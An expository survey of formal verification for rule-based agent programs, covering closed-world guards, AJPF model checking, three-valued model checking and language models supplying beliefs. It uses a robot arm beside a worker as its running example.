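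Before any percepts arrive, all three worlds remain, so the guard `~where(right)` fails and the right-hand arm stays still. If the light barrier shows that the worker has come in, the agent rules out the `outside` world. If a camera then shows that the left half is empty, only `right` remains, and the agent knows where the worker is although no sensor has observed that half.

Even a guard with `not` is safe in this setting. The guard `not possible(where(right))` passes only when evidence has eliminated every world in which the worker is on the right, so it is equivalent to `~where(right)`. Gelfond's restated closed-world rule similarly required that no answer set contain the hazard.

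The extension would also handle the pallet better. If the camera detects the worker on the left, the right-hand arm is permitted to run. When the worker steps out of sight, Jason deletes `where(left)`. The extension cannot restore individual worlds, so after any deletion it returns to the original list and applies the remaining beliefs. This restores the world in which the worker is on the right, and the arm loses its permission. Vezina and Esfandiari count this as a limitation because the agent can end up less certain than it should be, but for the arm it is the safer error.

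They developed the method for a contest in which agents on a grid see only their immediate surroundings. In their example on a map of 25 cells, an agent that perceives an obstacle below it and free cells on the other sides could be in either of two places. The shortest route to its target starts left from one place and right from the other. Their plan then moves the agent in a direction that is *possibly* correct. That is sensible when a wrong move wastes only time, but a robot arm should move only if a collision is impossible.

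Vezina and Esfandiari measured the computing time on a desktop computer. For the contest's official map of 2,500 cells, with 61 perceptions for each, building the worlds took 14 seconds, an update 75 milliseconds and a query 16 milliseconds. Agents in the contest have 4 seconds to choose each action, so an agent might miss its first three turns and then keep up easily. An update and a query together take about 0.09 seconds, which would fit within the 0.85 seconds for which a clearance of the cell remained valid. After a restart, though, the arm would have to wait for the worlds to be built before moving.

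The number of worlds can grow quickly because the extension starts from every combination of the listed values. If each zone of a workshop can be occupied or empty independently, 13 zones give 8,192 worlds. A 14th zone doubles that to 16,384, which is more than the 10,000 worlds in the largest model that Vezina and Esfandiari timed.

The extension does not resolve contradictions either. If the belief base contains both `where(right)` and `~where(right)`, no world is consistent with both, so the Jason program has to prevent or handle that case.

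The list of values also still relies on a closed-world assumption. The extension cannot add worlds while the agent is running, so the programmer has to anticipate every situation. If the cell has a roof walkway that the `range` rule leaves out, no world places the worker there, so `possible(where(walkway))` already fails before any sensor has reported anything.

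## Model checking agent programs: what a proof about beliefs shows (2003–2016)

A reviewer can check one guard by reading it, but an agent program may contain dozens of plans, any of which might start the arm. A model checker goes through every run of such a program. Between 2003 and 2016, researchers at the University of Liverpool and their colleagues built model checkers for agent programs and applied them to rescue robots, satellites and unmanned aircraft. They mostly proved *belief-level properties*, which state what the agent believes when it acts. A safety engineer approving a robot arm wants proof of a *world-level property*, such as "nobody is in the cell when the arm runs". If a person in the cell is unrecorded, the agent can run the arm while believing the cell is empty, which satisfies the belief-level property but violates the world-level one.

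### From AgentSpeak to AJPF

Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2003) began with AgentSpeak(F), a restricted version of AgentSpeak, and translated its programs into the input language of Spin, an existing model checker. The restrictions keep the number of possible states finite, for instance by limiting how many beliefs an agent can hold at once. Their later overview, *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, also describes a translation into Java for a second checker, Java PathFinder.

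In their case study, one robot carries rubbish across a 5 × 5 grid to another robot, which burns it. Spin confirmed one property in about 66 seconds, using 333,413 states. Only one of the six properties they tested failed, and it linked a belief to a fact about the simulated environment. Whenever the first robot believes there is rubbish where it is standing, there should eventually be rubbish at the second robot's position. The researchers had expected this to hold, but it fails if the second robot burns the last piece while the first is still standing beside it and has not yet updated its beliefs. The first robot then still believes the rubbish is there, although it is gone and no more will arrive.

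In *Model checking agent programming languages*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011) provide a Java toolkit for building interpreters for BDI languages, including GWENDOLEN. The toolkit avoids the tedious and error-prone work of writing a new translation for every agent language. Their checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), runs the agent's program in such an interpreter and explores every path it can take. AJPF therefore checks the program itself, not a simplified model of it, which makes it slower.

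### What the checker means by "believes"

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* sets out AJPF's property language. The formula B f means that the agent believes f, where f must be an atom without variables, such as `person(cell)`. Two definitions matter most here:

B f is true if and only if agent ⊨ f

¬φ is true if and only if φ is not true

Each programming language has its own rules for what follows (⊨) from the agent's beliefs. Formulas can also contain □ for "always" and ◊ for "eventually".

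When the belief base is empty, B person(cell) is false, so ¬B person(cell) is true. The property language can thus directly express "the agent does not believe that a person is in the cell", but not "the agent believes that no person is in the cell", because B ¬person(cell) puts a negation where only an atom is allowed. The toolkit's guards do distinguish the two, as Dennis and colleagues mention in a footnote. In the older system for AgentSpeak(F), the two statements meant the same thing because Bordini and colleagues assumed a closed world, in which an agent counted as believing ¬φ whenever φ was missing from its belief base.

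*Practical Verification* blurs the distinction when it introduces its approach. Traditional verification tries to prove □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. The paper replaces this with □B ¬bad, which it explains as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". But that explanation describes a different formula, □¬B bad. To write the property in AJPF, an engineer has to choose between two versions, the second of which needs a separate atom such as `safe`:

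| Formula | Meaning | If the belief base is always empty |
|---|---|---|
| □¬B bad | the agent never believes that something bad is happening | holds |
| □B safe | the agent always believes that it is safe | fails |

The more cautious wording depends on whether the atom names a danger or a safe state. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) discusses a satellite that should intend to return to its path when it notices that it has strayed. The paper writes this condition as B ¬on_path. An AJPF user could write ¬B on_path instead, which would also require the satellite to react when it has lost its position data.

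### A robot that searches for survivors

In one of the examples in *Practical Verification*, a robot searches a collapsed building for a buried person. It may leave when it has found the person or believes that the area is empty. The GWENDOLEN program defines an empty area as follows:

`B area_empty :- ~(B square(X,Y) & ~B empty(X,Y));`

Under this rule, the robot believes the area is empty if there is no square that it does not believe to be empty. It clears each square by recording `empty(X,Y)`, but it does so under the guard `~B human(X,Y)`, that is, when it is in the square and has no belief that a human is there. The path from `area_empty` to `human` therefore contains three negations. Because this number is odd, a missed survivor can only push the robot towards believing that the area is empty.

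If the robot has no map, its belief base contains no `square` facts, so no square can fail the rule's test. The robot therefore believes that the area is empty before it has moved, and its plan for leaving applies at once.

To check the program, the researchers replaced the sensors with a simulated environment. Their method is to work out from the program which percepts it can receive, then have AJPF try every combination. Here, each time the robot looks, the environment chooses at random whether the robot sees a human, and AJPF follows both branches. If the environment supplied no percepts, AJPF would check only the runs in which the robot sees nobody, because the belief that it sees a human can come only from perception.

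AJPF confirmed two properties on a 3 × 3 grid:

1. Whenever the robot believes that it can leave, it believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty. In symbols, □(B can_leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area_empty)).
2. If the robot never believes that it sees the human, it eventually believes that it has visited each of the nine squares.

Both properties still hold if the sensors miss a person lying under rubble. Fisher and colleagues say the robot has not acted incorrectly in that case, because it made the best decision it could with the information it had.

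To conclude that the robot really finds the human, *Practical Verification* adds three assumptions about the world. The first, `correct_sensors`, is that the robot believes it sees the human if and only if they are in the same square. The second, `correct_movement`, is that the robot believes it is in a given square if and only if it is there. The third is that the human stays in one place.

The proof starts from the supposition that the robot never believes it sees the human. By the second verified property, the robot eventually believes that it has visited every square, and by `correct_movement` it has. One of those squares contains the human, who hasn't moved. By `correct_sensors`, the robot must have believed that it saw the human when it was there, which contradicts the supposition. So at some point the robot does believe that it sees the human, and by `correct_sensors` it is right.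 The researchers also proved this automatically with a theorem prover. Without the third assumption the proof fails, since the human and the robot might keep missing each other.

The assumption `correct_sensors` rules out false alarms, which would send help to an empty square, and missed survivors, who would be left behind. A robot that leaves because it believes the area is empty depends only on the sensors not missing survivors.

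A second robot, which removes the rubble, lifts the human only when it believes `clear`. Until then, it keeps lifting rubble. The researchers could not prove that it would eventually free the human, because its sensors might never report that the rubble had been cleared. They therefore had to assume that whenever the robot intends to free the human, it eventually believes `clear`.

### Three properties of the robot arm

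In GWENDOLEN, the arm's absence guard is `~B person(cell)` and its clearance guard is `B clear(cell)`. Suppose that the agent checks its guard at the very moment the arm starts, and that a request to run the arm can arrive at any time. The table shows whether three properties hold at that moment under each guard:

| When the arm starts | Absence guard | Clearance guard |
|---|---|---|
| the agent does not believe that a person is in the cell | holds | holds only if the agent never believes both `person` and `clear` |
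| the agent believes that the cell is clear | fails | holds |
| nobody is in the cell | holds only if the agent has recorded every person present | holds only if every recorded clearance is true |

AJPF can check the first two properties. With the absence guard, it finds a run that violates the second property because the arm starts while the belief base is empty. With the clearance guard, it tries every combination of percepts and finds a run with both `person(cell)` and `clear(cell)`, which violates the first property. The engineer can then add `~B person(cell)` to the guard or state the assumption that the sensors never deliver both.

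The third property is about the real cell, which AJPF has no access to. Its property language includes an operator for facts that hold in the agent's environment, but during verification that environment is another program. If the simulated camera reports every simulated person, the absence guard will pass. To find the dangerous run, the engineer has to simulate a person whom the camera misses. If the engineer leaves that case out, AJPF will not report the omission, because its formulas can only be true or false, not "unknown".

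The conditions in the last row of the table can be written as two assumptions:

Complete records: person(cell) ⇒ B person(cell)

True clearances: B clear(cell) ⇒ ¬person(cell)

Under the absence guard, the arm starts only when the agent does not believe `person(cell)`. If the records are complete, the agent believes `person(cell)` whenever somebody is in the cell, so nobody is there when the arm starts. Under the clearance guard, the arm starts only when the agent believes `clear(cell)`. If that belief is true, nobody is there.

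Neither guard is safe under a weaker assumption. With the absence guard, a request will start the arm if it arrives while someone is in the cell unrecorded. With the clearance guard, a false clearance can let a request start the arm while someone is inside.

If the agent never believes both `person(cell)` and `clear(cell)`, and its records are complete, so that it records `person(cell)` whenever somebody is in the cell, then every clearance it records is true. If it recorded `clear(cell)` while somebody was inside, it would also have recorded `person(cell)` and would believe both, which the first assumption rules out.

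The converse is false. An unplugged camera never records a false clearance, because it records nothing, but it also doesn't record the person standing in front of it. So the clearance guard needs the weaker assumption as long as the beliefs are consistent. If they can conflict, as when the pressure mat reports a person and the camera reports an empty cell, every person can be recorded while a clearance is false.

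The weaker assumption doesn't guarantee that the arm will ever run, just as the lifting robot might never free the human. To prove that the arm eventually runs, the engineer would have to assume that clearances arrive when the cell is empty.

For an arm with a single plan, the result depends almost entirely on the assumption about the sensors, and model checking adds little. It becomes more useful as programs grow. In the rubbish-collecting example, checking revealed that a plan with an empty guard made the robot behave inconsistently when it passed a second piece of rubbish while delivering the first. Fisher and colleagues report that failed attempts to verify the satellite program exposed several bugs, including one in which a message that arrived during a repair could make the satellite try to move to two places at once.

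### Properties that hold because nothing happens

Suppose an engineer has proved that whenever the agent believes a person is in the cell, it eventually believes that the arm has stopped:

□(B person(cell) ⇒ ◊B stopped(arm))

An implication is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the property is *vacuously* true if no run ever produces the belief `person(cell)`. AJPF would then report success even if somebody deleted the plan for stopping the arm.

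A mismatch between names, such as `human(cell)` for `person(cell)`, can cause this. The printed rescue robot example has a similar mismatch, since its partial program listing records the belief `leave` but the verified property refers to `can_leave`. This is probably a simplification for publication, but if the program that AJPF checked had the same mismatch, the property would have held without testing anything.

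The usual remedy is *vacuity detection*, which checks whether each part of a formula affects the result. An engineer can do this by hand for the arm's property by replacing its conclusion with something that is always false. The new property is equivalent to □¬B person(cell), which means that the agent never believes a person is in the cell, and AJPF's language can express it. It should fail, with a counterexample run in which the belief arises. If it holds, the original property was vacuous.

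Vacuity detection works only on the runs that the model checker explores. The simulated environment supplies `person(cell)` in some of those runs, so the property passes the vacuity test. Once the arm is installed, the percepts come from a real camera. If the camera's cable comes loose, the belief never arises, and the verified property is vacuously true. To detect such a fault, the operators have to test the equipment, for example by putting a dummy in the cell every morning and checking that `person(cell)` appears.

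### Hazards that the program does not name

*Practical Verification* takes the percepts from an analysis of the agent's program, so when it says that its method checks how the agent behaves "no matter what information it receives", this covers only information the program can receive. If the arm's program uses the percepts `person(cell)` and `clear(cell)`, AJPF tries the four combinations. It never tries a run in which a driverless cart has entered the cell, because the program has no predicate for a cart.

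In *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018) describe a robot that looks after an elderly person and has ten possible perceptions, including "low battery", "refused medication" and "persistent immobility". They define a situation as the set of perceptions that are true, together with the negation of every other perception on the list. If P is the set of true perceptions, the situation is:

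S = P ∪ {¬p : p is on the list and not in P}

This is Reiter's closed-world assumption applied to ten atoms. If the robot fails to detect that the patient has stopped moving, the situation contains "not persistently immobile". This looks like an observation but follows only from the lack of one, so a guard that required this negative would be an absence guard.

A fire in the kitchen is not on the list, so the situation contains neither the fire nor its negation. Ten perceptions allow 1,024 situations, and a model checker could check them all, but none would include a fire. Liao and colleagues expect the list to grow as such robots become more sophisticated, but somebody has to think of a hazard before adding it.

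A clearance guard can protect against some hazards that nobody listed. Suppose a scanner compares the cell with a stored scan of the empty cell and reports `clear(cell)` only if the two match. If a cart were in the cell, the scanner would withhold the clearance, even though the arm's program never mentions carts. With absence guards, the programmer would need a separate predicate for each kind of intruder. The scanner would still miss hazards it cannot measure, such as a gas leak.

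### Choosing the most ethical plan

The Liverpool researchers also used AJPF to verify ethical decisions. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) report that they could verify that an agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier paper from the same group, describes their first prototype, in which an agent controls an unmanned aircraft and has a ranked list of ethical concerns, such as not harming people and not damaging property. When its ordinary plans fail or none applies, the agent requests new ones from a separate planner. The planner labels each plan with the concerns it might violate, and the agent picks the plan with the least serious violations.

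In one example, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. Another aircraft, with people on board, is crossing the runway ahead, and a member of the airport staff has strayed onto the ground to the right. The planner returns three plans, whose possible violations have ranks from 1, the least serious, to 4:

| Plan | Possible violations |
|---|---|
| turn left | damage to the aircraft itself (1), collision with runway lights (2) |
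| turn right | damage to the aircraft itself (1), collision with a person (3) |
| continue straight on | collision with the manned aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left.

For the formal verification, Dennis and colleagues used a different scenario, in which another aircraft approaches head-on and may appear or disappear at any time. AJPF explored every order in which the agent might try its plans. It confirmed, for each of four ethical concerns, that if the agent believes its chosen plan violates the concern, it also believes that every untried plan violates that concern or another that is at least as serious. Each proof covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

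These proofs show that the agent applies its ranking correctly to the labels it receives. But if the planner in the runway example did not know about the staff member, it would label turning right only with damage to the aircraft. Turning left would also risk damaging the runway lights, so the agent would choose to turn right, towards the staff member.

Properties of the verified form would still hold. For the concern about damage to the aircraft, the agent would correctly believe that every other plan violates a concern at least as serious. For the concern about people, the "if" part would be false, because the agent has no belief that its plan endangers anyone.

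When a plan has no label for a concern, the agent assumes that the plan does not violate it, just as an absence guard treats a missing `person` fact as an empty cell. A safer design would require the planner to report on every concern for every plan and treat each missing report as a violation. The three plans and four concerns on the runway would then need twelve entries instead of five. This design would still fail if the planner wrongly reported that turning right endangered nobody.

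The agent may also never get as far as asking for the ethical plans. The prototype contains this rule:

`B all_well :- ~B brakesCompleteFailure;`

If nothing reports that the brakes have failed, the agent believes that all is well and requests a normal take-off route. The verified properties concern how it chooses between ethical plans, so they do not cover this mistake.

The qualification "to the best of its beliefs" is therefore important, but it can easily get lost. The earlier paper concludes that "we can be certain the agent will always make the most ethical choices". *Formal Raising* (2026) describes the research as showing that formal verification can establish that an agent selects the most ethical available plan under a specified policy, but it leaves out the agent's beliefs. Somebody deciding whether to certify the aircraft could easily read either statement as a guarantee about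 what will happen to the person on the runway.

Dennis and colleagues state some of the limits themselves. They assume that the designer knows every context in which the aircraft will operate, and leave unknown contexts for future work.

### Why verify beliefs instead of the world?

One reason Fisher and colleagues give for verifying what an agent believes is that nobody has an exact model of the real world, so nobody can say for certain what effect an action will have. *Practical Verification* adds that a detailed model of the world tends to hide its assumptions in its code. By contrast, anyone who reads the proof about the rescue robot can see that it depends on `correct_sensors` and ask whether that assumption is realistic.

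The second reason is that we should judge an agent somewhat as we judge a human. Fisher and colleagues regard people as behaving safely if they consider all the information they have and competently make the safest decision they can. Verifying an agent's beliefs lets us distinguish an agent that knowingly chooses a dangerous action from one that causes danger by accident. When authorities certify an aircraft, they usually assume that the pilot will try to keep it safe, but they can examine an agent's choices in detail. Fisher and colleagues say that someone must also analyse how accurate the agent's beliefs are, but treat this as a separate task.

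The first reason is convincing. The second seems to require more than a proof that the agent never acts while it believes somebody is in danger. An agent with an absence guard and an unplugged camera satisfies that property, but it acts like a worker who starts the arm with their eyes shut and later explains that they hadn't known of anybody inside. We would not call that worker competent, because they should have checked the cell first. By the same standard, the engineer should verify that the agent believes the cell is clear whenever the arm starts. AJPF can check this without a model of the real cell, because it is still a property of the agent's beliefs.

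Fisher and colleagues verified properties of both kinds for an unmanned aircraft that must follow the Rules of the Air. One rule requires an aircraft near an aerodrome to make all turns to the left unless told otherwise. They describe their property as applying when the agent "believes it has not been told to do otherwise", but the formula contains ¬B toldOtherwise, which means only that the agent does not believe it has been told otherwise. If the controller's instruction to turn right gets lost, the agent keeps turning left and the property still holds.

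Another rule forbids an aircraft to taxi without permission, which they express as:

□(B taxiing ⇒ B taxiClearanceGiven)

If the message giving permission gets lost, an agent that satisfies this property stays where it is.

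## Three-valued model checking and its later use on agents (1999–2026)

AJPF has no verdict for a property that depends on facts missing from its model. In 1999, Bruns and Godefroid described a model checker with a third verdict, "unknown", in *Model Checking Partial State Spaces with 3-Valued Temporal Logics*. They worked at Bell Laboratories on systems with too many states to explore in full, and wanted to know which results from the explored part also hold for the whole system. They also suggested using the method when some variables cannot be read at certain points in a run, as happens when a camera is unplugged.

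### Models with unknown facts

Model checkers commonly work on a *Kripke structure*, which consists of a set of states, the atoms that are true in each state, and arrows that show which state can follow which. In Bruns and Godefroid's *partial* Kripke structure, an atom can also be unknown in a state, written ⊥. If S is the set of states and P the set of atoms, the labelling is a function

L : S × P → {true, ⊥, false}

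Within a state, formulas follow Kleene's tables. With the values ordered false < ⊥ < true, "and" takes the lowest value of its parts and "or" takes the highest. The temporal operator "always φ" takes the lowest value that φ has in any reachable state. For "eventually φ", the checker finds the highest value of φ along each run and then takes the lowest of these.

Suppose a vision program is starting up and `clear` is unknown in the first two states of the only possible run. If `clear` is true in the third state, "eventually clear" is true. If `clear` stays unknown for the rest of the run, "eventually clear" is unknown.

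A *completion* of a partial model assigns true or false to every unknown. Bruns and Godefroid proved that if a formula is true or false in the partial model, it has the same value in every completion. This holds because, under Kleene's tables, a definite value never depends on which value an unknown is given.

A completion may also give the same unknown different values on different visits to a state. If `person` is unknown in a state the arm keeps returning to, somebody may be in the cell on the first visit and gone by the second, so the guarantee also covers people who enter and leave the cell.

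### Two ordinary checks

An engineer does not need a special tool to compute the three-valued verdict. Bruns and Godefroid, in *Generalized Model Checking*, show how to get it from an existing model checker:

1. Rewrite the formula so that "not" appears only directly in front of atoms.
2. Replace each negated atom with a new one, such as `no_person` for `¬person`. The new atom has the opposite value to the old one, and is unknown wherever the old one is.
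3. Run a *pessimistic* check, which treats every unknown as false. If the formula holds, the verdict is "true".
4. Otherwise, run an *optimistic* check, which treats every unknown as true. If the formula fails, the verdict is "false".
5. If neither check settles the matter, the verdict is "unknown".

A three-valued check takes at most two ordinary two-valued checks, so its running time grows with the size of the model and the formula at the same rate.

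The pessimistic check and the closed-world assumption both treat missing facts as false, but they handle negated facts differently. When the camera reports nothing, the pessimistic check makes both `person` and `no_person` false, while the closed-world assumption makes `person` false and therefore `no_person` true. For a property that requires an empty cell, the closed-world assumption is thus the same as the optimistic check, which can show that a property definitely fails but never that it definitely holds.

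### The arm under three readings

Take an arm with the absence guard `not person(cell)`, and suppose that somebody has always requested it to run and that every reported person is really there. Three states are enough:

| State | Belief base | Arm | `person`, in the cell itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | empty | still | unknown |
| stop | `person(cell)` | still | true |
| go | empty | running | unknown |

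From each state, the system can move to "stop" or "go". The property to check is that whenever the arm runs, no person is there:

□(run ⇒ ¬person), or equivalently □(¬run ∨ ¬person)

If missing facts count as false, `person` is false in "go", so the property holds in all three states and the verdict is "holds".

With three values, the property is true in "start" and "stop" because the arm is still. In "go", `¬run` is false and `¬person` is unknown, so "`¬run` or `¬person`" is unknown. The verdict is the lowest value across the three states, which is unknown.

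A safety engineer may instead require the property to hold under every way of filling in the unknowns. The arm violates this stricter requirement, and the counterexample is a run from "start" to "go" with somebody in the cell. The design therefore doesn't rule out the arm running beside a person, although in another completion the cell is empty whenever the arm runs.

For the clearance guard `clear(cell)`, suppose that every clearance is true when the arm acts on it:

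| State | Belief base | Arm | `person`, in the cell itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | empty | still | unknown |
| stop | `person(cell)` | still | true |
| go | `clear(cell)` | running | false |

The system can now also stay in "start" or return to it, because the arm waits when the camera reports nothing. Although `person` is still unknown in "start", this no longer matters, and all three readings agree:

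| Reading | Absence guard | Clearance guard |
|---|---|---|
| missing facts are false | holds | holds |
| three values | unknown | holds |
| required under every filling-in | violated | holds |

The verdicts differ because of one entry, the value of `person` in "go". That value would also be unknown for the clearance guard if clearances could be wrong, and it would be false for the absence guard if the camera recorded every person. The engineer has to fill in that entry, so a reviewer can ask what justifies the value.

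### A person or no person

Evaluating a formula part by part can give "unknown" even when the answer is certain. Bruns and Godefroid's example is `p ∨ ¬p` in a state where p is unknown. In the cell, this would be "there is a person or there is no person", which is true in every completion. But both parts are unknown, so the whole formula comes out unknown. The two checks also give "unknown", because the pessimistic check makes both `person` and `no_person` false, which is impossible in a real cell.

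The problem also affects formulas that are not true by logic alone. Godefroid and Piterman give an example in *LTL Generalized Model Checking Revisited* with two whole-number variables, x and y. In its second step, the program sets x to twice the result of an unknown function and y to a result of the same function. The property requires y to be odd at that step and, at every step, either x to be odd or y to be even. Since x is even at the second step, y would have to be both odd and even. No version of the function can satisfy the property, but the three-valued check gives "unknown" because it evaluates the two requirements on y separately.

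Bruns and Godefroid therefore proposed a stronger, *thorough* semantics. A formula is true if every completion satisfies it, false if none does, and unknown only if some do and others do not. A checker can find the verdict by answering two questions:

1. Does any completion satisfy φ? If not, φ is false.
2. Does any completion satisfy ¬φ? If not, φ is true.

If both answers are yes, φ is unknown. "A person or no person" is now true, as it should be. The arm's property under the absence guard stays unknown, because the cell may or may not be empty when the arm runs.

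The extra precision can require much more computation. When every atom is unknown, checking a formula means determining whether any system could satisfy it, which is itself a hard problem. For CTL, a common language for temporal properties, the ordinary three-valued check takes time proportional to the length of the formula times the size of the model. Under the thorough semantics, the worst-case time grows exponentially with the length of the formula (the problem is EXPTIME-complete).

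For LTL, a language that describes individual runs, Bruns and Godefroid also claimed an exponential bound, but Godefroid and Piterman found an error in the proof. The correct bound is doubly exponential (the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete). For a formula of length n, the time can grow like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, which is about 4.3 billion at n = 5. But Godefroid and Piterman point out that formulas are usually short, and that the time grows only polynomially with the size of the model, which is usually larger than the formula.

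Godefroid and Huth (2005), in *Model Checking Vs. Generalized Model Checking*, found that for many formulas of practical interest the ordinary three-valued check is as precise as the stronger semantics. The arm's property is one of these formulas because it contains `person` only in negated form. The pessimistic check therefore corresponds to a real possibility, that somebody is in the cell whenever the model leaves this open. The same holds for any property in which no atom appears both with and without a negation, and a reviewer can confirm this by reading the formula.

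### Agents that see only part of the system

Researchers later applied three-valued model checking to multi-agent systems, mainly to make large models smaller. Their checkers merge many states into one abstract state. An atom that is true in some of the merged states and false in others is unknown in the abstract state. Because the merging made it unknown, splitting the abstract state again may settle it. Splitting cannot settle an atom that is unknown because the data is missing, such as whether somebody is standing in front of an unplugged camera.

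Lomuscio and Michaliszyn (2015), in *Verifying Multi-Agent Systems by Model Checking Three-valued Abstractions*, used a logic that can express what a group of agents may be able to achieve and what each agent knows. An agent *knows* φ if φ is true in every state the agent can't distinguish from the actual one. Anything an agent knows is therefore true, whereas a belief in AJPF can be false. A controller with an absence guard and an empty belief base doesn't know that the cell is empty, even when it is, because the controller's internal state would be the same if an unrecorded person were inside.

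In their main example, a sender transmits 32 bits to a receiver over a channel that can drop messages. The full model has about 10¹⁹ states. Lomuscio and Michaliszyn examined three properties:

| Property | States in the first abstraction | First verdict |
|---|---|---|
| the sender and the channel may be able to ensure that the receiver learns a given bit | 4 | true |
| the channel may be able to block the acknowledgement forever | 2 | true |
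| the sender and the channel may be able to ensure that the acknowledgement arrives | 2 | unknown |

For the third property, their procedure finds the smallest part of the formula that is still unknown and splits the abstract states in which it is unknown. The verdict then becomes true. But the refined model still has roughly 10¹⁹ states, only about 4.3 billion fewer than the original, and they showed that no smaller abstraction would settle the property. The paper demonstrates the method without a tool, and a program might well have been unable to finish this last step.

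In 2016, Lomuscio and Michaliszyn presented a tool, MCMASPA, in *Verification of Multi-Agent Systems via Predicate Abstraction against ATLK Specifications* and tested it on two systems with infinitely many states. In one, two trains share up to ten tunnels, and each tunnel's controller uses an unbounded counter to track which train has crossed more often. In the other, one agent sends up to 20 numbers to another by repeating a signal the right number of times.

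| System | Largest abstract model | Time to build it | Time to check it | True | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trains | 123,904 states | 25 minutes | 0.9 seconds | 4 properties | 1 property |
| number transmission | 4,192,256 states | 98 minutes | 3.7 seconds | 1 property | 1 property |

Two of the seven verdicts were unknown, and both involved counting. MCMASPA could not establish that a controller and a train can bring the count to 10, because it had merged the counts from 1 to 9 into one state. Adding one to such a count may or may not give 10, so the abstract state has no guaranteed next step. It also could not show that the transmission ever ends, because it did not distinguish a sender with one signal left from one with fifty left. MCMASPA did not yet refine its abstractions automatically. Seven properties chosen by the tool's designers are too few to estimate how often engineers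 would get "unknown" in practice.

This method can also return "true" for an ability that an agent lacks the information to use. To keep checking fast, Lomuscio and Michaliszyn let an agent act differently in two situations even if its internal state is the same in both. They acknowledge that their operators generally express what agents *may* be able to ensure. In this sense, a controller with an unplugged camera may be able to run the arm exactly when the cell is empty, although it cannot tell when that is. To find out what a controller can do with the facts it has, an engineer needs a stricter definition, under which the same internal state always leads to the same choice.

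That stricter definition makes checking much harder. *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) explains that if agents also remember everything they have observed, no algorithm can decide every case. A third truth value allows a partial solution. In *An Abstraction-refinement Framework for Verifying Strategic Properties in Multi-agent Systems*, Belardinelli, Ferrando and Malvone replace a system whose agents have imperfect information with an abstraction whose agents have perfect information, which a checker can handle. They prove that the abstraction preserves three-valued satisfaction, so the checker can return "unknown" when it cannot decide. In *Agent-based Abstractions for Verifying Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Imperfect Information*, Belardinelli and Lomuscio estimate an agent's abilities from below and from above, much as the pessimistic and optimistic checks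 do for facts.

*Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (Belardinelli, Ferrando and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to a more expressive language for strategies. Little new three-valued work on agents seems to have appeared in 2025 and 2026. *ATL*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) instead sped up the checking of strategic properties with algorithms that handle many states at once, and tested them on synthetic benchmarks and a cybersecurity scenario.

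### What to do with an "unknown"

An "unknown" verdict will frustrate an engineer who has waited an hour and a half for it. Such verdicts may also be common in large systems, because only a very coarse abstraction saves much work, and coarse abstractions lose information about which atoms are true and which steps are possible.

Defenders of the method can reply that an "unknown" shows the engineer where to look. In *From model checking to a temporal proof for partial models*, Bernasconi, Menghi and colleagues (2017) trace a "maybe" result for one model to a single atom, `fl`, whose value is open in two states. Whoever completes the design only has to decide those two values. They also explain that a checker can return a run that might violate the property. For the arm, this would be the run from "start" to "go".

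This reply is convincing when the missing fact is a design decision or a detail that the abstraction has hidden, because someone can then settle it before the system goes into use. No one can settle in advance whether a person is in the cell, because the answer changes from minute to minute. The engineer can, however, settle how the arm obtains the answer, for example by replacing the absence guard with a clearance guard and then testing whether the clearances are true. "Unknown" is still more useful than "holds", the closed-world result for the same arm, because "holds" would give the engineer no reason to change anything.

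The method helps only with gaps that somebody has marked as unknown. If the engineer's model sets `person` to false whenever the camera reports nothing, no unknown remains and the verdict is "holds". A driverless cart also produces no "unknown" if the model has no atom for it.

If the checker often returns "unknown", a busy team might also be tempted to approve any property that the checker has not shown to be false. For the arm, the team would then be relying on the optimistic check alone, and the absence guard would pass just as it does under the closed-world assumption.

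## Language models that supply the facts (2020–2026)

In the agents described so far, a programmer decides how a measurement becomes a fact, such as the nuclear inspection robot's `too_close`. A language model can do this instead by reading a message, a log or an image and writing predicates for a rule-based agent. The agent can then use information in forms that its programmer never planned for. But the model may leave out a hazard that the text mentions, and an absence guard then passes just as it does when a camera is unplugged.

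### From a shift log to a belief base

Suppose a language model turns the shift log of the robot cell into facts for the arms' controller. One entry reads: "Pallet moved to the left half at 9:10. Marek still changing the belt on the right." Here are two possible translations:

| Facts in the belief base | Guard `not person(right)` | Right-hand arm |
|---|---|---|
| `pallet(left)`, `belt_work(right)`, `person(right)` | fails | stands still |
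| `pallet(left)`, `belt_work(right)` | passes | runs next to Marek |

The second translation omits a fact, but every fact it includes is true and correctly written. A parser would therefore accept it, and so would a reviewer who checked each of those facts against the log. The guard gives the same result whether a camera failed to detect Marek or a language model failed to mention him.

The log is still available after the mistake, though, so an investigator can later compare it with the facts. A programmer can also guard against this particular omission by adding the rule `person(Z) :- belt_work(Z)`, since somebody must be doing the work.

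Better syntax doesn't help with missing facts. *NL2LOGIC* (2026) presents a method for translating English sentences into first-order logic by having a language model fill in the parts of a syntax tree. With the small model Gemma-2-2B, the share of syntactically correct formulas on one set of problems was 94 per cent, up from 25 per cent with an earlier method. With larger models it reached about 99 per cent. Some of the remaining errors were gaps inside a formula, such as an atom without a relation name. A program can find these because the format requires a name there, but it can't find a missing formula about Marek in the same way, because no format requires one.

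### How current systems fill the belief base

ChatBDI lets people type messages to Jason agents. Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, in *Let Me Talk to You!* (2025), explain that it first collects each agent's vocabulary, including the literals in its plans' guards. It then processes a message in three steps:

1. It finds the literal closest in meaning to the message, by comparing *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent meaning.
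2. A language model decides whether the user is telling the agent something, asking a question or requesting an action.
3. The language model adapts the literal to fit the message.

If the user is telling the agent something, Jason adds the resulting literal to the belief base.

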